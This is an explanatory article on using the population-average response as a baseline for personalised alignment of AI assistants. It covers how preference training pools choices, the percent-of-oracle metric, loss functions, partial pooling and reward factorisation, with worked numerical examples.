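# The population-average response as a baseline for personalised AI alignment

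## What a population-average response is and how it is scored

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with what people intend and prefer. Developers align assistants that run on large language models largely by collecting people's judgements of the assistant's answers and training the model towards the answers they liked. This produces one assistant for everybody. Personalised alignment instead tries to fit the answers to each user, and it needs a baseline, which is a simple method that a more elaborate one ought to beat. One such baseline is the population-average response. A developer finds out what people want on average, has the system write the answer that fits those average wishes, and gives every user that answer. This requires nothing from the user, since the system asks no questions and keeps no history.

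### One question, two users

Suppose a physical therapist and a patient with a sore back both ask an assistant how best to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants clinical terms and some account of the research, while the patient wants plain words and some reassurance. Neither mentions these preferences.

A generic response is one the system produces without information about anyone's preferences. Here it might be: "Treatment options include staying active, anti-inflammatory medication, heat, physical therapy and, in rare cases, surgery. Consult a healthcare professional."

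Now suppose the developer has surveyed people who ask this question, and most of them were patients. Using the survey's mean preferences, the system might write: "Most back pain gets better within a few weeks. Keep moving as much as you can, and use heat if it helps. See a doctor at once if your legs go weak or you lose control of your bladder." This is the population-average response, and the system gives it to the therapist as well.

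An oracle response is what the system writes when given the user's true preferences. For the therapist, it might be: "For non-specific low back pain, begin with education and exercise therapy. Manual therapy is a reasonable adjunct, though trials mostly find small, short-term effects. Screen for radiculopathy and cauda equina syndrome first." The patient's would be much like the population-average response, with more on why the pain is probably not dangerous.

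The medical content hardly differs between these answers, but they suit different readers. To measure how well a response suits someone, researchers use criteria, which are dimensions on which a response can suit or fail a user, such as level of detail or use of jargon. A preference profile lists the criteria a user cares about and the level wanted on each. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses simulated users, also weights each criterion by how much it matters to the user, with the weights adding up to 1. Its profiles depend on the task as well as the person. For example, someone may want a lot of jargon when studying for a medical exam but none in a medical emergency.

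Profiles cover only a few of the things a user might care about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which each task has 20 to 30 criteria and the average user cares about two to four of them.

To build a population-average response, a developer averages the users' profiles on each criterion and gives the result to the language model as if it described the individual user. If nine in ten users are patients who want terminology at level 1 out of 5, and one in ten is a therapist who wants level 5, the mean is 1.4 and the therapist gets lay language. With equal numbers of each, the mean would be 3, which neither group wants. Bose and colleagues conclude that a response fitted to the mean will fail users whose preferences are far from it. The number of such users and how badly the response fails them depend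 on the population.

### How preference training pools many people's choices

Few developers collect preference profiles. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses choices between responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The developer combines many annotators' picks into one dataset, which records each prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not who made the choice. The developer then uses this dataset to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

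The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If two responses to the same prompt, A and B, have scores r(A) and r(B), the model gives the probability that an annotator picks A as P = σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the picks in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

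In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the personalised score as r(x, y, u), for a prompt x, a response y and a user u. Ordinary training leaves out u and fits r(x, y) to everyone's choices together. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the resulting pooled reward model "vanilla".

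A model that scores responses without knowing the user cannot distinguish a divided population from one that shares a mild preference. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators always pick A and the other 30 always pick B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The lead is the same if all 100 annotators lean mildly towards A and each picks it seven times in ten. The model fits the pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the average of the individual annotators' choice probabilities, and that average is 0.7 in both cases. Collecting more choices between pairs does not necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such choices cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences when annotators differ, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

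The pooled score can differ from mean preferences. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for the ideal case, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. In that case, the pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

The response that a pooled reward model scores highest can differ from the population average. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators want terminology at level 2 and 40 want it at level 5, and each picks whichever response is closer to their own level. The mean is 3.2, so a population-average response would sit near level 3. When the annotators compare responses at levels 2, 3 and 5 in pairs, 60% prefer level 2 to either alternative, and 60% prefer level 3 to level 5. The pooled reward model therefore scores level 2 highest, and training on its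 scores would push the assistant towards the majority's taste and away from the mean. With a different mix of people, the Borda score can favour a bland compromise, which is the classic complaint about the rule.

The ranking also depends on the candidate answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores, whereas a mean profile depends only on the people. Some developers also take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which discards the size of the minority and applies another voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the score reflects how the developer sampled and combined the judgements, so pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference". These effects matter little where annotators largely agree, and pooled training has done well on such tasks.

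### Four comparators

A claim that some personalised method "beats the baseline" can therefore mean several things.

| Comparator | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic response | The question alone | One response for all users |
| Population-average response | The question and a population's mean preferences | One response for all users |
| Pooled reward model | Many people's choices between responses | A score for any response, the same for all users |
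| Oracle response | The question and this user's true preferences | A response for this user |

Beating the generic response is the easiest claim to make, but a system can do it without learning anything about the user. For example, it could ask a user five questions, ignore the answers, and write in plain language for everyone. It would still beat the generic response if most people liked plain language. Comparing the system with the population-average response controls for this, because that response already reflects what most people like. When Bose and colleagues prompted a language model to question simulated users before answering, its responses beat the generic response on all four datasets but fell short of the population-average response on each.

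The generic response also reflects other people's tastes. Developers have usually trained the assistant that writes it on pooled preferences, so its default habits reflect what past annotators liked across many kinds of questions. But when it answers, the assistant has no information about what people want from this particular question. The population-average response is built from that information, which someone has to collect first. Bose and colleagues compute their averages from other users' complete profiles.

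Comparisons with a pooled reward model differ because a reward model scores responses and does not write them. Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of people's choices that it predicts correctly. Accuracy counts every pair of responses, including pairs of bad ones, but the user sees only the system's final response. A personalised reward model may therefore predict a user's choices better than the pooled one and still lead to answers that suit the user less than a population-average response would. The pooled score can also differ from mean preferences, so a personalised model that beats the pooled model does not necessarily beat the mean.

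The oracle response is an upper reference point. A method can come close to it without understanding the user, because the population-average response also comes close when the user has ordinary tastes. Studies of recorded choices usually have no user profile to supply, and Dong and colleagues instead use the consistency of the user's own choices as the upper limit. They call the gap between the pooled reward model's performance and that limit the room for personalisation. This room is small when people agree with each other or when individuals contradict themselves.

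### Percent of oracle

Researchers need to score each response before they can place a method between the generic and the oracle response. Li and colleagues use a language model to grade the response from 0 to 5 on each criterion in the user's profile, based on how well it matches the level the user wants. A long, thorough answer gets a low grade on detail if the user wanted a short one. The response's score is the sum of the grades, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

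The second step is to rescale, so that the generic response sits at 0 and the oracle response at 100:

percent of oracle = (method − generic) / (oracle − generic) × 100

Each word in the formula stands for that response's score. In the therapist example, technical terminology has a weight of 0.6 and research evidence has a weight of 0.4. Suppose the judge grades the generic response 3 and 2 on these criteria. Its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. The oracle response gets 5 and 4, for a score of 4.6. The population-average response, which uses lay language, gets 1 and 2, for a score of 1.4. Its rescaled score is (1.4 − 2.6) / (4.6 − 2.6) × 100 = −60. The negative score means the generic response would have served the therapist better.

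| User | Generic | Population-average | Oracle | Percent of oracle for the population-average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 75 |
| Therapist | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | −60 |

With nine such patients for every therapist, the population-average response scores 61.5 overall, a respectable figure that hides the therapist's score of −60. Any average over users can hide very low individual scores in this way, whichever method produced the responses.

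Negative scores are fairly common in real evaluations. Li and colleagues recorded a score of −50.4 for OpenAI's o3 model on a set of logic problems. The model could question simulated users before answering, but its responses suited them less than the generic ones did.

Two properties of the measure limit how far one can compare its values. First, a score of 100 means only that a method did as well as the same language model does when given the true profile, which is easier to match if the model follows instructions poorly. Second, the method's gain over the generic response is divided by the gap between the generic and oracle responses, so when that gap is small, trivial differences become large percentages. If the generic response scores 4.3 and the oracle response 4.5, a method that scores 4.1 gets −100.

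### Cold start and shared structure

A cold start occurs when a system has no history for the user it is serving, as with new users. Bose and colleagues argue that the problem also returns for familiar users whenever a task raises criteria that their earlier conversations never touched. For example, knowing how someone likes their code explained may not help much in predicting how they want to hear about back pain.

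A system can give a generic or population-average response in a cold start, before it knows anything about the user. To do better for a particular user, it needs some information about them, and people will not answer many questions. Bose and colleagues allow five. If the system learned about only one criterion from each answer, five questions would leave most of the 20 to 30 criteria uncovered, and many of the questions would be about criteria that don't matter to the user, who cares about only a few.

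Shared structure might let a system learn more from those few answers. It consists of regularities across people, such as correlations, user types or common factors, that let a few facts about a user predict others. In an example from Bose and colleagues, someone who worries about whether a medicine is safe probably also wants reassurance more than clinical depth. Their method, PEP (Preference Elicitation with Priors), learns such correlations from other people's profiles. Xie and colleagues describe the same idea at the level of groups. One person's feedback is often too sparse to learn from, so it helps to use feedback from people with similar preferences.

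The population-average response takes the mean on each criterion separately and ignores correlations between criteria. Until the user has revealed a first fact, the natural estimate on every criterion is still the population mean, so a method that uses those correlations starts from the average and can improve on it only as the user gives answers. The evidence therefore needs to show how much of the distance from generic to oracle the average already covers, and how much using the correlations can add.

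## How well one response can serve everyone, in theory

Suppose 60% of users want an answer at detail level 2 and the other 40% want level 5. A developer who can give only one response must choose one level for everyone, and the best choice depends on how much worse the response is for users who wanted a different level.

Under squared error, the loss is the square of the distance between the level a user wants and the level they get, so missing by three levels produces nine times the loss of missing by one. The best single level is then the mean, 3.2. The loss is 1.2² = 1.44 for each user who wants level 2 and 1.8² = 3.24 for each user who wants level 5. The expected loss is 0.6 × 1.44 + 0.4 × 3.24 = 2.16.

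Under absolute error, the loss is the distance between the response's level and the level the user wants, and the best response is at the median. The median here is level 2, the level wanted by the middle user when users are ordered by preference. A response at level 2 matches the majority exactly and misses the minority by three levels, so the expected loss is 1.2, compared with 1.44 at the mean. If only an exact match counts, the best response is at the mode, the level that the largest number of users want. This is also level 2, which matches 60% of users, while the mean matches none.

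| Response | Squared error | Absolute error | Users matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 3.60 | 1.20 | 60% |
| Level 3.2 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0% |
| Level 5 | 5.40 | 1.80 | 40% |

Squared error is a plausible rule for detail, since most readers will put up with an answer that is slightly too long but not with one that is five times too long. Exact match suits the choice of language, because an answer half in Spanish and half in Portuguese serves neither group of readers. The population-average response uses the mean on every criterion, so it is the best single response only where something like squared error holds.

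### Variance as a cost and a ceiling

Let θ be the level a user wants, μ the population mean and a the level of the response. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(θ − a)²] = Var(θ) + (a − μ)²

Var(θ) is the variance, the average squared distance between what people want and the mean. The second part is the penalty for placing the response away from the mean, and it is zero when a = μ. The average response therefore has a loss equal to the variance, which is where the 2.16 comes from. A perfectly personalised response has zero loss, so the variance is the most that personalisation can gain over the average response. A real system gains less, because it has to estimate what each user wants.

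If half of the users want level 3 and half want level 4, the variance is only 0.25, so personalisation has little to offer. The variance rises to 4 when the two halves want levels 1 and 5. The other scoring rules also limit how much personalisation can gain. In the 60/40 example, it can reduce the absolute error by at most 1.2, and under exact match it can satisfy at most the remaining 40% of users.

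The same formula shows what determines the average response's percent of oracle. Suppose the generic response sits at level g and the oracle response fits every user exactly. Under squared error, the average response then covers this share of the distance between them:

(g − μ)² / (Var(θ) + (g − μ)²)

In the 60/40 example, the average response scores 60% of oracle when the generic response is at level 5, 23% when it is at level 4, and 2% when it is at level 3. The users and the average response are the same in all three cases. A high score for the average response can therefore mean that users agree, or merely that the generic response was far from what most of them wanted.

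### Why the average reward is the usual target

Developers usually see which responses users choose, not what level each user wants, so theorists work with rewards, which are numbers for how much a user values each response. Each user's reward function then includes the scoring rule, which sets how reward falls with the distance between the response's level and the level the user wants. The response with the highest average reward is at the mean of the wanted levels if reward falls with the square of that distance, and at the median if it falls in proportion to it.

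In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask which ways of combining users' rewards into one give a well-defined problem. They require every set of rewards consistent with people's choices to lead to the same ranking of responses. This is hard to satisfy because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a user's choice depends only on the difference between their rewards for the two responses. Adding 10 to all of a user's rewards would not change any of their choices, so we cannot infer the user's zero point from the data.

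The max-min rule picks the response whose lowest reward across users is highest. If Ann's rewards for responses A and B are 4 and 1, and Ben's are 0 and 2, the lowest rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to both of Ben's rewards doesn't change his choices, but it raises A's lowest reward to 4 while B's stays at 1, so the rule now picks A. The average favours A both times, by 2 to 1.5 and then by 7 to 6.5.

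Shirali and colleagues prove the general version. If shifts in zero points must not affect the ranking, the change in the aggregate from one response to another can depend only on how much each user's reward changes. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' rewards plus a constant (an affine aggregation) meets this requirement. A formula that always gives the same ranking as such a sum would work equally well. The result rules out max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies users' rewards. Equal weights give the average reward, and they argue that unequal weights need a strong justification.

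Averaging preferences across people still requires a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model provides one by inferring the strength of a person's preference from how consistently they choose one response over another. A one-point difference in score then means the same probability of choosing the higher-scoring response for everyone. But an annotator who chooses carelessly will appear to care little, even if their preferences are strong, so the assumption is harder to defend for real annotators than in a theorem.

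### What preference training computes instead

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Relative to the original model, it makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. These shifts in probability act as implicit scores, which training fits to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO does not maximise the average reward when users differ. With unlimited data, its implicit scores rank responses by Borda score, as a pooled reward model's scores do.

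They build on *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which proved the result for reward models. That paper is about hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, such as who is choosing. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A response with a higher score is predicted to win more often, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

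An example from their proofs shows how the two aggregates can differ. In it, 100 users value three responses as follows, and each user always picks the response they value more.

| Response | 60 users | 30 users | 10 users | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response A has by far the highest average, and 60% of users prefer it to B. But 90% of users prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C, so B wins more comparisons overall and preference training would favour it. If the developer had left out C, training would have favoured A.

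Comparisons can also fail to show how strongly users feel when choices are noisy. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users value one response at 0.5 and a second at 1. The other 10% also value the first at 0.5, but find the second offensive and value it at −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the first response and −0.1 for the second. Yet the second wins 56% of comparisons, because the majority slightly prefers it and an offended user can do no more than reject it every time. A user who valued it at −100 would have almost the same effect on the data.

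The Borda score can also favour a middle option. Shirali and colleagues imagine equal numbers of users who strongly want long summaries, users who strongly want short ones, and users who slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long tie for the highest average reward, but DPO prefers medium, which wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. The example shows only that rankings by average reward and by Borda score can differ. In a real population, the middle option could win or lose.

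The Borda ranking can also depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and calculated that different sampling could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. These calculations rely on an assumed choice model, and no assistant was trained on the survey answers. They still suggest that the problem extends beyond invented examples but is far from universal, since the ranking held for the other 80% of questions.

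Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average if people's deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, independently across responses. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people much more than others, as A does in the table.

### How well a developer can compute the average

Pairwise choices that don't record who made them don't reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and they may not reveal the average either. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half the users value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. If people always pick the response they value more, both populations split evenly between A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that no method using only these choices can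 determine which response has the higher average. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility result to noisy choices, including those in the Bradley-Terry model.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β describes how reliably people pick the response they value more. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. At β = 5, a person comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so any method delivers at most about 40% of the best average utility in its worst population.

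For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice that bound, and it can be far worse if the developer also limits how far the model may move from the original. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, seeks a mix of responses that no other mix beats in pairwise choices, and its worst case matches the bound. Worst cases are weak evidence about ordinary populations, but they show that even a perfectly executed pooled method can fall far short of the best achievable average.

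Under extra assumptions, a developer can do better with the same data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, standard training recovers a weighted mean of users' preferences. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over pairs of responses, where p is the user's probability of picking one response over the other. This value is 0.25 for a user who is torn on a pair and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure, so standard training gives less weight to people with firm views. The sign estimator instead fits only which response in each pair was chosen more often. This recovers the ranking of responses by average reward if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean.

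They tested the estimator on simulated personas modelled on real people, without enforcing symmetry. Disagreement with the population's true average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The estimator also compared favourably with methods that track individual users' choices. However, it would not help the offended 10% in the earlier example, because their preferences are not symmetric with the majority's, and an estimator that follows the 56% majority still picks the response they find offensive.

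Another remedy is to collect different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people give numerical ratings, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the average exactly in theory, though this assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way. Shirali and colleagues show that linking only two choices by the same annotator allows an approximate correction to DPO. With labels from every type of user, their method can recover the average consistently, but it has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, this method raised reward models' agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They suggest it may be more practical to train a reward model for each type and average the results.

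### A fair baseline

A badly computed average is easier to beat than a well computed one. In the earlier example of users who want levels 2 and 5, suppose a pooled reward model has led the assistant to give everyone the majority's level 2. Its expected loss under squared error is 3.6. A personalised system with a loss of 2.5 would improve on that, but giving everyone the average, level 3.2, would reduce the loss further, to 2.16. Perfect personalisation could save the full 3.6, but 1.44 of that saving (40%) comes from correcting the average, which requires no knowledge of any individual.

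The opposite mistake is also possible. If absolute error describes these users better, the mean gives an error of 1.44 and level 2 gives only 1.2, so a study that uses mean preferences has a baseline that is too easy to beat. A convincing test of personalisation would compare personalised responses with the single response that scores best under the rule used to judge them.

### For and against a single response

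A single response has practical advantages that its expected loss does not measure. It needs no personal data. Because it is the same for every user, a developer can check it once, and nobody gets a worse answer because the system misjudged who they were. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy is essential when a system cannot observe a user's type, and may be preferable where accepted standards of truth or safety matter more than taste.

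Personalisation also introduces errors. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how one model for everybody is biased because people differ, while separate models vary more by chance because each learns from less data. Partial pooling is a compromise that mixes a person's own data with the population mean.

A shared response requires no personal information from users, but its privacy advantage is limited because computing the average properly from annotators' choices generally requires some record of which annotator, or which type of annotator, made them. A shared response also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, since their answers affect what everyone gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is open to this kind of manipulation, and Park and colleagues propose charging annotators in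 a way that makes honest reporting their best option.

The main objection to giving everyone the average response is that it serves minorities worse than the majority. In the earlier example of nine patients for every therapist, the average response used terminology at level 1.4. Under squared error, the loss is 0.16 for each patient and 12.96 for each therapist, which is 81 times as much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so preference training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who depend on the grants. The Borda count causes this problem, since the average reward would favour including the information. But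 counting strong preferences in full has risks too, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A developer could instead give some people more weight. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might favour disadvantaged groups. This need not raise the average loss much. In the 60/40 example, counting each minority user one and a half times moves the response from level 3.2 to 3.5, which is 1.5 levels from what each group prefers. The expected loss rises from 2.16 to 2.25.

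## When shared structure should beat the average, in theory

The population-average response has a squared-error loss equal to the variance of people's preferences, so personalisation can reduce the loss by at most that amount. It reduces the loss only if the system's estimate of a user's preference is more accurate than the population mean. When the system knows little about the user, its estimate can easily be less accurate.

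### Estimating one preference

Suppose the only criterion is level of detail, and the levels people want vary around the population mean μ with variance τ². The system asks a user how much detail they want, but the answer is only a rough guide, since people misread questions or answer with one occasion in mind. We assume this noise has variance σ² and is independent from one answer to the next.

With n answers from the user, the system has three ways to estimate the level they want. It can ignore the answers and use μ, as the population-average response does, for an expected squared error of τ². It can take the mean of the user's answers, ȳ, for an error of σ²/n. Or it can use partial pooling, which moves from the population mean part of the way towards the user's answers:

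estimate = μ + w(ȳ − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The weight w rises from near 0 towards 1 as people differ more and their answers become more reliable. The expected error is 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²).

Suppose τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, so that the noise in one answer has four times the variance of people's real preferences.

| Answers from the user | Population average | User's answers alone | Partial pooling |
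|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The user's answers alone predict worse than the population average until n reaches σ²/τ², which is four answers here. If people differed less, with τ² = 0.25, matching the average would take 16 answers. Partial pooling beats the average from the first answer because it moves the estimate only part of the way from the population mean towards the user's answers. If the population mean is level 3 and the user's only answer is level 5, that answer gets a weight of 0.2 and the estimate is 3.4. With four answers averaging 5, the estimate would be 4.

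*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) concerns federated learning, which trains models on many people's data while the data stay on their devices. It proves that one model for everybody is optimal in the worst case when people's data differ by less than a certain threshold, and that a separate model for each person is optimal when they differ by more. Partial pooling can still have a lower error than either method without contradicting this result, because worst-case theorems of this kind usually ignore constant factors. In the example above, partial pooling can at most halve the error of whichever simple method is better, and it does so only at the break-even point. With one answer or with 16, it reduces that error by only 20%.

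These errors are also averages over users, so partial pooling can have a lower average error while serving nearly half of users slightly worse. After one answer, its expected error is 0.64d² + 0.16 for a user whose preferred level is d away from the mean, while the population average has an error of d². The population average is exactly right for a user at the mean, so partial pooling can only do worse for them. It helps users who are more than two-thirds of a level from the mean, which is about half of them if preferences follow a normal distribution. For someone two levels away, it reduces the error from 4 to 2.72.

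### How partial pooling can lose to the average

The formula for the weight needs τ² and σ², which the developer has to estimate. Suppose τ² is really 1 but the developer sets it to 9, perhaps after studying an unusually varied group of people. The system then puts a weight of 9/13, or about 0.69, on a single answer. The expected error is

(4/13)² × 1 + (9/13)² × 4 ≈ 0.09 + 1.92 ≈ 2.0

which is twice the average's error of 1. Nearly all of it comes from noise in the user's answer. With this setting, the system needs four answers before it beats the average, whereas with the right setting it needs one.

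Partial pooling beats the average for any weight between 0 and twice the correct one. The correct weight on one answer is 0.2 here, so any weight below 0.4 works, and the developer could set τ² as high as about 2.7 without doing worse than the average. Setting τ² too low is safer than setting it too high, because a weight that is too small ignores some of what the user has revealed but never raises the error above the average's. A developer who is unsure how much people differ therefore has a reason to keep estimates near the mean.

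Underestimating the noise has the same effect as overestimating the differences between people. A system that treats every answer as exact gives it a weight of 1, and its error after one answer is 4.

### Predicting one preference from another

Partial pooling on each criterion separately leaves every criterion the system has not asked about at its population mean. Correlations between criteria can improve those estimates too.

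Let x be a user's distance from the mean on technical terminology and y their distance from the mean on research evidence. Both have variance 1, and their true correlation is ρ. Suppose the system knows x exactly and predicts that y equals rx, where r is the correlation the developer has assumed or learned from other people. The expected squared error on research evidence is

E[(y − rx)²] = 1 − 2rρ + r²

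The population-average response predicts that y is 0, which gives an error of 1. If ρ is positive, using the correlation reduces this error only when r lies between 0 and 2ρ. The error is smallest when r = ρ, where it is 1 − ρ².

| True correlation ρ | Assumed correlation r | Error (population average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

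A weak correlation helps little and is easy to misuse. If the true correlation ρ is 0.2, using that exact value reduces the error by 4%, while using an assumed value r of 0.6 increases it by 12%. A strong correlation can remove about half of the error, and using it can still help when r is far from ρ.

Weak correlations can together improve predictions when several criteria reflect a common factor, such as a general taste for technical writing. Suppose all pairs of criteria have the same correlation ρ and the system learns a user's exact preferences on k of them. The best prediction for any other criterion has an error of 1 − kρ²/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If the system asks about five criteria, this error is 0.89 when ρ is 0.2 and 0.36 when ρ is 0.7. If there are 20 criteria in total, the reduction in error applies to each of the 15 that the system did not ask about.

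Real answers are noisy, and the noise carries over to the predictions. Suppose again that an answer has a noise variance of 4, and the system applies the correct correlation of 0.7 as if the answer were exact. The error on the other criterion is 2.47, far worse than the average's. If the system first discounts the answer for its noise, the error falls to 0.90. The correlations are therefore of little use unless the system also knows how reliable the answers are.

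The developer also has to estimate the correlations from a limited sample. If the true correlation between two criteria is 0.2, an estimate from 25 people's profiles falls outside the helpful range of 0 to 0.4 about 30% of the time. With 400 profiles this almost never happens. Twenty criteria have 190 pairs, so a small sample will produce many bad estimates. The developer therefore needs to shrink the doubtful ones towards zero.

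### Reward factorisation

Reward factorisation learns shared structure from people's choices between responses. It scores a response y to a prompt x for a user u as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of features of the response, which the developer learns from everyone's choices, and w_u is the user's list of weights for those features. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Two users can therefore disagree about a response even though its features are the same for both.

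Suppose the features are plain language and research evidence, and the assistant has two candidate answers to the question about back pain. The population's mean weights are 0.7 for plain language and 0.3 for research evidence, and the physical therapist's are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response | Plain language | Research evidence | Score with mean weights | Score with the therapist's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
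| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Response A scores highest under the mean weights, and response B scores highest under the therapist's weights. Because the score is linear in the weights, a response's score under the mean weights equals its average score across users. Selecting with the mean weights therefore maximises the average reward, which selecting with a pooled reward model does not necessarily do.

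Some differences in weights don't change the selected response. Response A scores 0.6 higher than B on plain language and 0.6 lower on research evidence, so anyone who gives more weight to plain language prefers A. A user with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 differs noticeably from the mean but would get the same response. Personalisation doesn't help this user, and an error in estimating their weights could make the system pick B.

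*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to fit such a model. The dataset has to show which choices came from the same annotator, but annotators can be anonymous. Training fits the features and the annotators' weights together under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns, so a small number of choices may be enough. Nobody has to explain their taste, because the features come from patterns in people's choices.

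The model needs enough features to represent how people differ, but Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many it can turn into a separate reward model for each annotator, leaving no shared structure to apply to a new user.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) follows the same two steps but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The model therefore cannot use a negative weight to represent a user's dislike of jargon and needs another feature, such as plain language, to do so. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues allows weights of either sign.

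### Guarantees when the shared features fit

Park and colleagues prove how close such a method can come to giving each user the best possible responses. They make four assumptions.

- Everyone's true reward has the factorised form, with the same k features for all users.
- The users' weights are diverse, meaning that they spread out over all k directions and do not bunch along a few.
- The data determine the features uniquely, apart from rotations that leave every score unchanged.
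- There are enough comparisons for averages in the sample to lie close to their true values.

Suppose N users each make n choices. Leaving out constants and a regularisation term, the expected reward that a user loses relative to a target policy, which can be the best policy for that user, is at most about

C × √( kL/(Nn) + (k + log(N/δ))/n )

Here L measures how complex the whole model is, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the responses the target policy would give. If annotators have compared only lay answers, C is large for the therapist, because the annotators' choices reveal little about which technical answer is best.

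The first term under the root comes from having to learn the shared features and everyone's weights. Sharing makes this term much smaller. Suppose a language model represents each response as 4,096 numbers and the method reduces these to ten features. For 1,000 users, the shared model requires estimating roughly 51,000 quantities, whereas separate models would require about 4.1 million.

The second term is the loss from having to learn one person's weights, and only that person's own choices reduce it. Park and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss of any method is at least proportional to √(k/n). Halving this lower bound takes four times as many choices from the user, however many other people have contributed. A new user gets much the same guarantee as the original users if the learned features fit them and they also supply n choices. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for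 a user with no history.

These results compare the method with a target such as the user's best policy, while the question here is whether it beats the population-average response. As n grows, the average's loss for a given user stays the same and the factorised model's bound falls. If the assumptions hold, the factorised model should eventually beat the average for any user whose best responses differ from the average ones. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not show how many choices this takes.

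User types are a coarser kind of shared structure. Park and colleagues analyse a method that sorts users into K clusters and trains one model per cluster. More clusters fit users better but leave less data for each model. As n grows, the method's guarantee improves more slowly than the guarantee for individual weights, partly because the proof must cover every possible way of sorting the users.

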